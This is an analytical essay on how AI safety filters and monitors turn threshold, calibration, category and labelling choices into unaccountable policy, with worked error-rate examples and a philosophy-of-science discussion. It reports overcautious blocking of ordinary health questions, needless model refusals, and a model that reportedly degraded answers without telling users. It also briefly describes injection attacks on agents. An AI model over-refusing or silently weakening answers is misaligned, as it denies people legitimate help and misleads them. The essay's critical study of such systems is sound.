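# Safety filters and monitors as unaccountable policymakers

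## What are safety filters and monitors, and when does one make policy?

A safety filter is an automated system that blocks, alters or reroutes content or requests as they pass through an online service. A monitor is an automated system that watches activity and flags it for a later decision, such as review by a person, a suspension or a report to the police. Social media companies use both on what people post, and AI companies use both on what people ask their models and what the models produce. Both systems are meant to enforce written rules. But those rules are general, and a filter has to either act on each item or let it through, so much of what people may say, ask or read depends on how someone set the system up.

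In June 2026 a team of hospital researchers asked Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released, "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" A filter against the misuse of biology, chemistry and hacking skills sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead. The same filter let "Does a lump mean cancer?" through. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reported that the filter diverted 243 of the 500 health questions the team tried. The team entered each question once and did not record the weaker model's answers, so the person asking may have lost very little.

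In one sense, Anthropic decided this openly. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company said it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" because a single misuse could be catastrophic. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Neither account suggests that anyone chose to treat survival questions differently from questions about lumps, a result that came from a chain of smaller choices.

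### One question's way through a filter

The chain starts with the written policy that the filter enforces, which a company's policy staff usually write. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that its Safeguards team writes the company's rules and has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety test them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, forbids users to design or produce biological weapons, or to make a pathogen more lethal or easier to spread. It does not forbid questions about cancer, and it exempts general explanations of how a condition or treatment works from the extra duties it places on medical advice.

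Someone, normally the filter's maker, then has to break the policy into a list of harm categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the manual for a free service that other companies can plug into their products, lists thirteen and defines them more finely than most written policies do. For example, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a service on a model or filter made by someone else, often uses the maker's list unchanged. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a filter designed for a general audience may be too strict for adults in private and too lax for a youth site. For Fable 5 at launch, the category was more or less all of biology, which includes ovarian cancer.

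The software then learns from labelled examples what belongs in each category. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional process, in which policy experts write guidelines, annotators use them to label content, and machine-learning teams train a model on the labels. Annotators disagree with one another. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old data is often impractical, so a model may go on applying a rule that its owner has dropped. Newer systems skip the labels and put the policy straight into a language model's instructions, so whoever writes the instructions decides how the policy is worded. Even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can alter the results. Anthropic's method combines written rules with training. To narrow the biology filter in August 2026, its staff rewrote the filter's list of rules, generated new training data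 from the list and retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, biology diversions fell by about 85%.

The training produces a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. A classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI model is called a guardrail model, and it is usually a language model itself. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces guardrail models to Llama Guard, which appeared in 2023 with six harm categories.

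In an example from OpenAI's manual, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The scores run from 0 to 1 and express the model's confidence that the picture belongs in the category, not how much harm it would do. Google's *Safety settings*, the equivalent manual for its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might well think "The robot slashed me up" more severe. Individual scores follow from the examples and the training, not from anyone's decision about each case, and in this sense no one at Anthropic decided about ovarian cancer.

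The threshold is the score above which the system acts. OpenAI's service flags the war-film frame for violence but not for graphic violence. Wherever the threshold is set, the filter will make some false positives (items it acts on although the rule allows them) and some false negatives (items it lets through although the rule forbids them). Reducing one generally increases the other, so choosing a threshold means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Anthropic strongly favors false positives over false negatives. It keeps a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get past. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the margin on the model's hacking filter was much larger than at any earlier launch.

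The number of errors a classifier makes depends on which rule defines an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company gave it. That scope includes virology and drug design, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question is not an error by this definition, even though nothing in the Usage Policy forbids vaccine research.

Sometimes the company that owns the model picks the threshold, as with Fable 5. Sometimes the deployer does. Google, for example, offers deployers four levels for each category, from "off" to "block most". If the deployer doesn't choose a level, the default applies. Google's default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is "off". Microsoft's default blocks violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm from medium severity upwards, according to its *Configure content filters*. Two firms with identical written policies could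 therefore enforce quite different rules if they both left the default settings in place.

A formula can also set the threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a technical paper on guardrail models, uses two. The first maximises the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items let through, so a percentage point of either counts the same whatever the harm. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received. This catches every known example, but a single one with an unusually low score can determine the threshold for everybody. Even a carefully chosen threshold may need to change later. OpenAI warns deployers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores, so policies that rely on those scores may need recalibration.

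The service's product and safety staff also choose what happens above the threshold. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Google's filter returns an error and no text. Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its reply. With a monitor, a person may review what was flagged. OpenAI, for example, scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. When a classifier flags an image, the company takes it down provisionally and a moderator looks at it. If it is illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Few items get this kind of review. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on automated content labelling, observes that policy teams can weigh only a tiny fraction of all moderation decisions, and the system's output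 stands for the rest.

The company also decides what to tell the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 shows a notice when it switches models, and that the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. But Fortune (2026) reported that at launch the model would give weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without saying so. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company may notify users when it takes action against them.

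The last step is an appeal, if one is available. Anthropic's help page offers a feedback button and mentions no appeal. OpenAI takes appeals by email and reverses the action when one succeeds. An appeal does not always reach a person. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case in which Meta's system removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times on a classifier score alone.

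### Rules inside the model and filters around it

A refusal can come from the model itself as well as from a filter. Developers train rules into the model by rewarding preferred answers or by having it criticise its own drafts against a written list of principles. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats this training as a separate layer and identifies needless refusal as its persistent fault. Users may be unable to tell which layer a refusal came from.

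The difference matters for who is in charge because a filter is much easier to change than a trained-in rule. The developer has to retrain the model to alter the rule. Because a filter sits outside the model, the company can keep it on for the public and loosen it for a few chosen users. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. The distinction also explains why Google's "off" is less drastic than it sounds. Google leaves the adjustable filters off because it expects the model's own training to cover most uses, and it always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, whatever the deployer chooses.

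### Answering for a decision, and being entitled to make it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour, and one can check whether it is met.

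Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens argues that it does, because this possibility separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". Consequences can include ruinous publicity and a forum's power to block or amend a decision, as well as legal penalties.

Under this definition, neither transparency nor participation amounts to accountability. Publishing how a filter works is transparency, which may give a forum information but does not require anyone to answer to it. Consulting experts beforehand, as Anthropic did when it redrew its biology filter, is participation, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A company that explains its filter after an outcry is somewhat accountable, since the press can be a forum and bad publicity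 a consequence, but this accountability is weak when the company chooses what to explain and when.

A separate question is whether the person who made a decision was entitled to make it. A legitimate decision-maker is a person or body with recognised authority to make a given rule, acting through a recognised procedure. A minister with authority over what public libraries block, for example, may still have no right to exercise it by telephoning an engineer. People disagree about who has this authority over any particular filter, and the definition does not settle it.

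### When a setting makes policy

The rule that people actually meet, as fixed by what the system blocks, allows or reports, is the de facto policy. It always differs a little from the written one. A filter has gone from enforcing policy to making it, with no policymaker behind it, when three things are true of a setting:

1. The setting changes what many people may do.
2. The written policy did not determine it.
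3. Nobody entitled to make the rule chose it or reviewed it.

An isolated filter error does not make policy because it affects too few people. A filter that blocks exact copies of images on a list named in the existing policy doesn't make policy either, because the existing policy leaves no choices open.

Fable 5's biology filter is a harder case. It changed what every user of the model could ask, and the written policy did not determine its setting. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its Usage Policy, which says that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". But people at Anthropic chose the setting knowingly, defended it in public and revised it two months later. Whether all three conditions hold therefore depends on whether a company is entitled to decide how much biology its own model will discuss. If it is, Anthropic was the policymaker and made the policy in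 an unusual place, so the conditions do not all hold.

A filter can meet the first two conditions and still be accountable. Meta's nudity classifier once removed an Instagram post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's written rules allowed uncovered nipples for medical and educational purposes. The effect reached well beyond one post and contradicted the policy. But the Oversight Board took up the case, examined how the classifier had failed and told Meta to improve it, which Meta did in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. The review came only after the classifier had been applying a different rule from the written one, but the Board could question Meta and judge its answers.

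The test matters most for settings that nobody reviewed. Suppose a small tutoring company builds on someone else's model and never opens the settings page. The vendor's default then determines what the company's pupils can read. The vendor chose that default for customers in general, and neither the tutoring company nor any school reviewed it. Public bodies can end up in the same position. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) studied government agencies that buy machine-learning systems the way they buy ordinary supplies. One of their examples, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, is a criminal sentencing tool, which is not a filter but raises the same problem. The state apparently let the software vendor decide how the tool should take account of a defendant's gender, with no clear sign that the state had deliberated about it.

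## Why is setting a threshold a policy choice?

Setting a threshold is a policy choice because it requires deciding how bad false positives and false negatives are. Once each kind of error has been given a weight, the threshold follows by simple algebra. The choice looks technical because the threshold is a single number that engineers usually set.

### From costs to a threshold, and back

Suppose a request has probability p of being forbidden. Call the cost of a miss (letting a forbidden request through) C_FN, and the cost of a wrongful block C_FP. Letting the request through does damage only if it is forbidden, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking it does damage only if it is allowed, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when

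p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and dividing gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this derivation to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. It assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that every miss in a category is equally bad. The second assumption is false for most filters, since a category such as violence covers both a death threat and a still from a war film. If some misses are worse than others, each item strictly needs its own threshold. Filters usually have one per category, so whoever sets it is averaging over mild and grave cases.

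Anyone who knows the threshold can also use the formula to calculate how bad one error must be, relative to the other, to justify it. A threshold of 80% implies that a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss, an example that *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, also uses. A threshold of 25% implies that a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful block, and even 50%, which looks neutral, implies that the two errors are equally bad. Moving from 80% to 25% therefore changes the relative weight of the two errors twelvefold without changing the wording of the rule. Meta lowered some of its thresholds in October 2023 without rewriting the policies they enforced.

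The ratio in this calculation describes how the filter treats people, not what anyone was thinking. An engineer may have picked 80% because it is a round number, but the filter treats people the same way whatever the intent. A philosophical paper, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), calls decision thresholds "value-laden" because they reflect how the decision-maker weighs the possible outcomes.

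### What the score has to mean

All this assumes that the score is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the items it scores at about 0.8 really are forbidden. Researchers check this by sorting items into bands by score, measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured a gap of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guardrail model that gives its score in one step, and a simple correction cut the gap to 1.5%. In a comparison model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, 99.8% of scores were pinned at 0 or 1. Moving that model's threshold from 80% to 25% would change almost nothing, so a deployer could hardly adjust the balance of errors. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) had already found that guardrail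 models tended to be overconfident and were badly calibrated when users tried to get round them.

Poor calibration hides the value judgement in a threshold but doesn't remove it. If only half of the items that score 0.8 are really forbidden, setting the threshold at 0.8 means treating wrongly blocking an item and wrongly allowing one as equally bad, even if the person who chose it didn't believe they were.

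### When harm is rare

If a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it receives 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. Even a filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags only 1% of the harmless ones would make 950 correct flags and 99,990 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. At one flag a minute, staff would need about 1,700 hours to review all the flags.

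The table adds two other invented settings for the same filter.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 70%, flags 0.1% of harmless requests) | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| Original (95% and 1%) | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Stricter (99% and 5%) | 990 | 10 | 499,950 | 0.2% |

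Moving from the looser setting to the original one catches 250 more harmful requests but also flags about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 360 for each extra catch. Moving from the original setting to the stricter one catches only 40 more harmful requests and flags about 10,000 harmless ones for each. An operator who keeps the original setting is in effect accepting 360 wrongful flags to catch one more harmful request, but not 10,000.

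Wrongly flagging more users in order to miss fewer harmful requests may be reasonable if a miss could help someone make a biological weapon and a flagged user only gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's safety margin rests on such a judgement. The same tradeoff would be absurd if a miss meant a rude joke and a flagged user lost an account. The error rates are identical in the two cases, so they aren't enough to decide where to set the threshold.

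Ratios in the hundreds or thousands seem inconsistent with thresholds of 80% and 25%. If a filter's scores were calibrated and its threshold were 25%, each flagged item would have at least a 25% chance of being harmful, so at least a quarter of the flags would be right. A filter whose flags are right less than 1% of the time must be flagging items on much weaker evidence.

An operator can set a policy they didn't intend by calibrating the classifier on test data that is half harmful and then using it on ordinary traffic. In the test data, a score of 0.8 means that a request is four times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If ordinary traffic has 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, the same score means a chance of harm of about 1 in 2,500. An operator who blocks at "80%" is therefore treating a miss as about 2,500 times as bad as a wrongful block, though they may believe that the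 filter prioritizes avoiding wrongful blocks.

Model updates, which OpenAI warns deployers about, can also change the balance of errors substantially. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the example above, that would mean about 1.5 million wrongful flags instead of 100,000. A standard check would have missed the change, because the classifiers still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target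 in the nine tests of the study's first phase, but the operator has to know to do this.

The formula also makes the moral assumption that costs to different people can be added together. Some people would deny that any number of mildly inconvenienced users could outweigh one death, and others would say that public policy makes such trades all the time. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) says that people who make decisions in the justice system without a statistical tool sometimes have an incentive to intervene too much, since many small costs to separate individuals are easier to accept than one large cost to the whole community. Filter operators probably have the same incentive, because the 99,990 wrongly flagged users don't know about one another, while newspapers may report a single miss.

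### Can experts leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science debated this problem long before content filters existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We ask for much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. It was already common in the 1950s to say that values affect what scientists choose to study, and the usual reply was that such choices come before the science proper. That reply doesn't answer Rudner, because accepting hypotheses is part of science itself.

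Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A lax standard produces more false positives and tends to lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while a strict one produces more false negatives and tends to lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Douglas observes that researchers usually take their standard from the habits of their field or from a statistical software package. A deployer who leaves a filter on its default setting does much the same thing.

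In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner about the scientist's job. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject any hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict can serve both. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet.

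Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He conceded that the difficulty might refute his own account, but denied that it could save Rudner's.

A classifier can do what Jeffrey recommends because it only produces a score, but a filter has to act on each request, and letting a request through is an action. So Jeffrey's argument doesn't show how to run a filter without value judgements. He agreed with Rudner on the central point that whoever acts on a probability must weigh the consequences of being wrong, but they disagreed about whether that person is the scientist.

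His argument still supports dividing the work. The maker of a classifier could publish calibrated scores, and each deployer could choose a threshold for its own users. A children's site and a service for adult novelists are like the doctor and the vet. The division fails when the deployer doesn't choose, as with the tutoring company that never opens the settings page.

Separating scientific advice from value judgements may also be harder than it looks. Douglas objected that scientists take some risks of error so early that the people making the eventual decision never hear of them. Speakers at the AAP conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Brisbane, argued in relation to climate change reports that experts who advise governments also help decide which options and outcomes are worth considering, so reporting only probabilities does not leave all the value judgements to politicians. In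 *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks some arguments that learning algorithms are value-laden are too quick, but accepts that building one in practice inevitably involves value judgements.

A system can come closer to Jeffrey's ideal by passing uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail model that decides only when its confidence is high enough. With well-calibrated scores, the model handled about three-quarters of the test cases by itself, compared with about two-fifths without them. When Na's ResponseGuard referred the half of cases with the lowest confidence scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. At that referral rate, a service with 10 million requests would have to send 5 million elsewhere.

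Referral also needs thresholds. Suppose a review counts as 1 unit of loss, a miss or a wrongful block counts as 10, and reviewers are always right. The operator then minimizes expected loss by allowing requests with less than a 10% chance of being forbidden, blocking those above 90%, and sending the rest to review. This means setting two thresholds instead of one, and estimating the loss from a review as well as from each kind of error. Somebody must also decide whether the user gets an answer before the review is finished.

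### Would a better classifier settle it?

An engineer could reasonably object that all this results from mediocre classifiers. As Douglas says, a better test can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the filter in the example still caught 95% of harmful requests but flagged only 0.01% of harmless ones. Roughly half of all flags would then be right, and wrongful flags would fall from 99,990 to about 1,000, which would matter far more to the people wrongly flagged than any argument about thresholds.

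With a better classifier, the operator would still have to choose how to use the improvement. It could catch the same number of harmful requests while wrongly flagging nearly 99,000 fewer users, or it could keep flagging 1% of harmless requests and try to catch the last 50 harmful ones.

Disputed cases are harder to resolve because people disagree about the right answer. Douglas describes rat liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study that regulators relied on heavily when they set limits for dioxins. In 1990 seven pathologists re-examined the slides at the paper industry's request. They used new categories meant to make the classification clearer but still could not agree on which growths were cancerous, so they decided by majority vote. Their results led Maine to relax its rules.

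Suppose a classifier could predict perfectly how each of the seven pathologists would vote. If four of them considered a slide cancerous, the best score the classifier could give it would be 4/7, or about 57%. A threshold of 50% for calling a slide cancerous would mean majority rule. A threshold of 80% would require six of the seven to agree, and a threshold of 25% would require only two. The predictions are already perfect, so more accuracy wouldn't help anyone choose between these voting rules. Whether a slogan is a threat or a political opinion is often the same kind of question.

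### What a proof about perfect guardrails adds

For some rules, no perfect filter is possible, even if nobody disputes what the rules forbid. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this using the theory of computation. It treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a filter as a program that blocks or passes each text. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given text is forbidden. The main theorem is that if a language model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

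If an algorithm can decide the policy, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, a perfect filter would provide such an algorithm. Given any text, one could search through the model's prompts and random choices until one of them produced that text, then check whether the filter blocked it. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, no perfect filter exists.

Any filter for such a policy must also make infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could in principle be corrected with a list of exceptions. A filter that never misses a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

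Many rules are decidable, such as a ban on listed phrases, even one that takes some account of the neighbouring words. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, which follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is also undecidable. However, a monitor that can see and stop every action of a running program can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions.

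The theorem shows much less about ordinary filters than its title might suggest. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and for a finite number a perfect filter always exists in principle, if only as a gigantic list. (For an undecidable policy, no general method will produce the list for every length.)

The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, since infinitely many mistakes can all be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, there is a filter that never passes a forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. It passes the commonly produced texts that are permitted and blocks everything else. Building it requires someone to know which common texts are permitted. And a low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare mistakes.

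The theorem also doesn't apply to a rule against hate speech until someone has specified exactly which texts the rule forbids, and people disagree about which texts those should be. For most filters, then, the 99,990 wrongful flags are a better reason than the theorem to regard the threshold as a policy choice. The theorem does rule out a general promise that enough engineering will eventually make the choice unnecessary for every rule. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers stop demanding that a system never produce outputs with a certain meaning or effect, and instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given kind of attacker.

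## Where else does policy enter a filter?

A filter's scores contain a good deal of policy even if nobody ever changes its threshold. They depend on which harms the maker chose for the classifier to detect, who labelled its training examples and in which languages, how someone worded its instructions, and even on a random number. A deployer that installs a ready-made filter adopts all of these choices.

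### The list of harms

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 harm categories for Llama Guard 3, the company's guardrail model. They include violent crimes, defamation and elections. The deployer's software puts the list into the model's prompt along with the conversation it should check. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the conversation violates. Deployers can rewrite the category descriptions; otherwise they get the categories Meta used in training.

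Meta borrowed most of this list. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 of the categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. Alibaba also borrowed a list for its guardrail model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) explains that the team adopted the 28 categories of S-Eval, a safety benchmark, because a new proprietary list could have introduced biases of its own. That is a sensible reason, but S-Eval's makers designed the list to organise tests. One category covers content that promotes "extreme selfishness". A category this vague does little damage in a test, but it can lead a filter to block somebody's message.

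A borrowed list of harms can be passed on again when a model is retrained for another region. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a guardrail model they built at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom by retraining Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese text. They wanted regional communities to be able to set safety standards "grounded in their own linguistic contexts". But they labelled the text using Llama Guard's categories, so the list of harms is still the one Meta took from MLCommons.

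The lists differ a lot on politics. Llama Guard's only openly political category is elections. Qwen3Guard, another guardrail model from Alibaba, has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. YuFeng-XGuard has no category named after politics, but its "Social Disruption" category includes incitement to "illegal assemblies".

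Three deployers with the same written policy and the same threshold could treat the same post differently because their filters use different lists of categories. Under YuFeng-XGuard's list, a call to join a march that the police have not authorised is a candidate for blocking wherever such a march is illegal. Under Llama Guard's list, the same call would at most count as a non-violent crime. A deliberate lie about a past government's record falls within Qwen3Guard's political category but has no obvious place on Llama Guard's list.

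A category's written definition doesn't fully determine what a filter flags. Chu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on 532 Taiwanese prompts that they considered harmless. Its stricter mode flagged only 21, but 18 of those were about politics. One flagged prompt asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its implications for Taiwan. The prompt contained no false claim, so Qwen3Guard's own definition doesn't seem to cover it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the subject is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

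A list written for one kind of harm may also work poorly on another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on AI agents, systems that send emails or move money on a user's behalf. On a small set of actions that Ray put together, the model flagged 85% of the rule violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. In a second test, it flagged 54% of instructions like those attackers plant in an agent's reading material to hijack it, and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary tasks. The rate of wrongful blocks was almost the same in both tests, so a more lenient threshold can't explain the drop in detection.

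Ray's explanation is that a list of content harms transfers only partly to violations by agents. Missing context may also have contributed, since the model saw the attacks in the second test as bare instructions, and an instruction to send a file can look innocent if you don't know who wrote it. That test also had only 35 attacks.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, found wider gaps when it compared 19 guardrails on rules taken from more than 150 policy documents. Llama Guard 4 caught 60% of violations of online communities' rules but only 3.4% of violations of rules drawn from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, although its list of categories includes privacy. Llama Guard 2 had caught 60% of the same GDPR violations. A company that used the model to enforce data protection rules and upgraded from version 2 to version 4 could have almost stopped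 enforcing them without changing its policy. Language models wrote the test cases, so the figures for real violations may differ, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the test alone.

### Labels and languages

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, so the people who label the examples can change the policy without changing the category names. The Qwen team's own results show how far labellers differ. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which a deployer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team scored both modes on public test sets using F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right.

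| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The strict mode is clearly better on one test set and clearly worse on the other because the labellers used different thresholds. A high benchmark score therefore means a filter's decisions match the judgments of a particular group of labellers.

Teams that train guardrail models often handle these conflicts by deleting the disputed cases. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard team merged many public datasets and had one language model relabel them while a second checked its work. Sometimes the new label reversed the old one, and the team discarded a portion of these conflicting examples, a step that involved about 10% of the data. Chu and colleagues had at least two people label each text and discuss any disagreement. Even so, only 1,589 of the 2,009 forum posts they selected ended up with a usable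 label. They dropped the other posts, roughly a fifth, because the annotators were unsure or the criteria didn't fit. A filter in use has to give a verdict on posts like these too, even though no annotator has decided what it should be.

The proportion of harmless examples in the training data also affects what a filter flags. The Qwen team found that doubling it, compared with an equal mix, made the model pass some borderline items that it would otherwise have flagged. The team used this effect to create the "controversial" label, training models on different mixes and applying the label wherever their verdicts conflicted. The label in Qwen3Guard therefore partly reflects the training ratios the engineers chose, not just what people disagree about.

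Language coverage is also uneven. The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data, another 11 languages make up most of the rest, and the others together make up less than 6%. Developers often fill such gaps by translation. The YuFeng-XGuard team translated labelled examples into other languages, kept the original labels, and removed examples whose label no longer matched after translation. The removed examples probably included some that speakers of the other language would judge differently, and a local filter needs to learn those cases.

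In Chu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 harmful Taiwanese prompts, or 44%. About 69% of these misses were phrased as idle questions, a form of Taiwanese internet slang that people use to insult others indirectly. One was how many more years it would take for gay people to die out, now that they could marry. After retraining on about 16,000 local examples, the model missed 6% of harmful prompts, and its rate of wrongful flags fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

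This comparison favors the retrained model, because its training and test examples came from the same pool. Mandarin also isn't one of Llama Guard 3's officially supported languages. But a deployer in Taiwan who used it anyway would in effect have a rule against hatred in standard phrases and a much weaker one against hatred in local slang, which would leave the targets of that slang less protected. Research on older toxicity classifiers found the opposite error too. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) cites studies in which moderation fell too heavily on some social groups because of the dialects they used.

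Retraining on local text doesn't necessarily remove foreign judgements. Chu and colleagues scored everything with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, to decide which texts people should label. They took their harmless examples from the texts with low scores. If both services gave a Taiwanese insult a low score, the insult could have entered the training data as an example of acceptable speech.

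### The wording of the instructions

When a language model reads the policy from its prompt, the policy's wording can change the verdicts even if its meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music service and moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several versions. The model was 78.90% accurate with a version that altered the punctuation and 78.97% accurate with one that used more concise phrasing, but its verdicts on some of the requests differed between the two.

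Two versions of a filter can be equally accurate and still disagree on many requests. Each version here was wrong about 21% of the time, so choosing one over the other could change anywhere from almost none of the verdicts to about 42% of them, depending on how much their errors overlapped. Palla and colleagues report the differences by category, which is enough to show that the versions were not interchangeable. A company that compared only the overall scores would have seen no reason to prefer either version, and might have left the choice to whoever was editing the prompt.

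*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found larger effects in a related setting. It used a language model to judge whether other models' answers were harmful, and tried 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The judge counted 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one version and 37.5% under another. Most of the variation remained when the versions differed only in surface phrasing. The study tested judges for benchmarks, not live filters, but a guardrail model that reads its policy from a prompt does much the same job.

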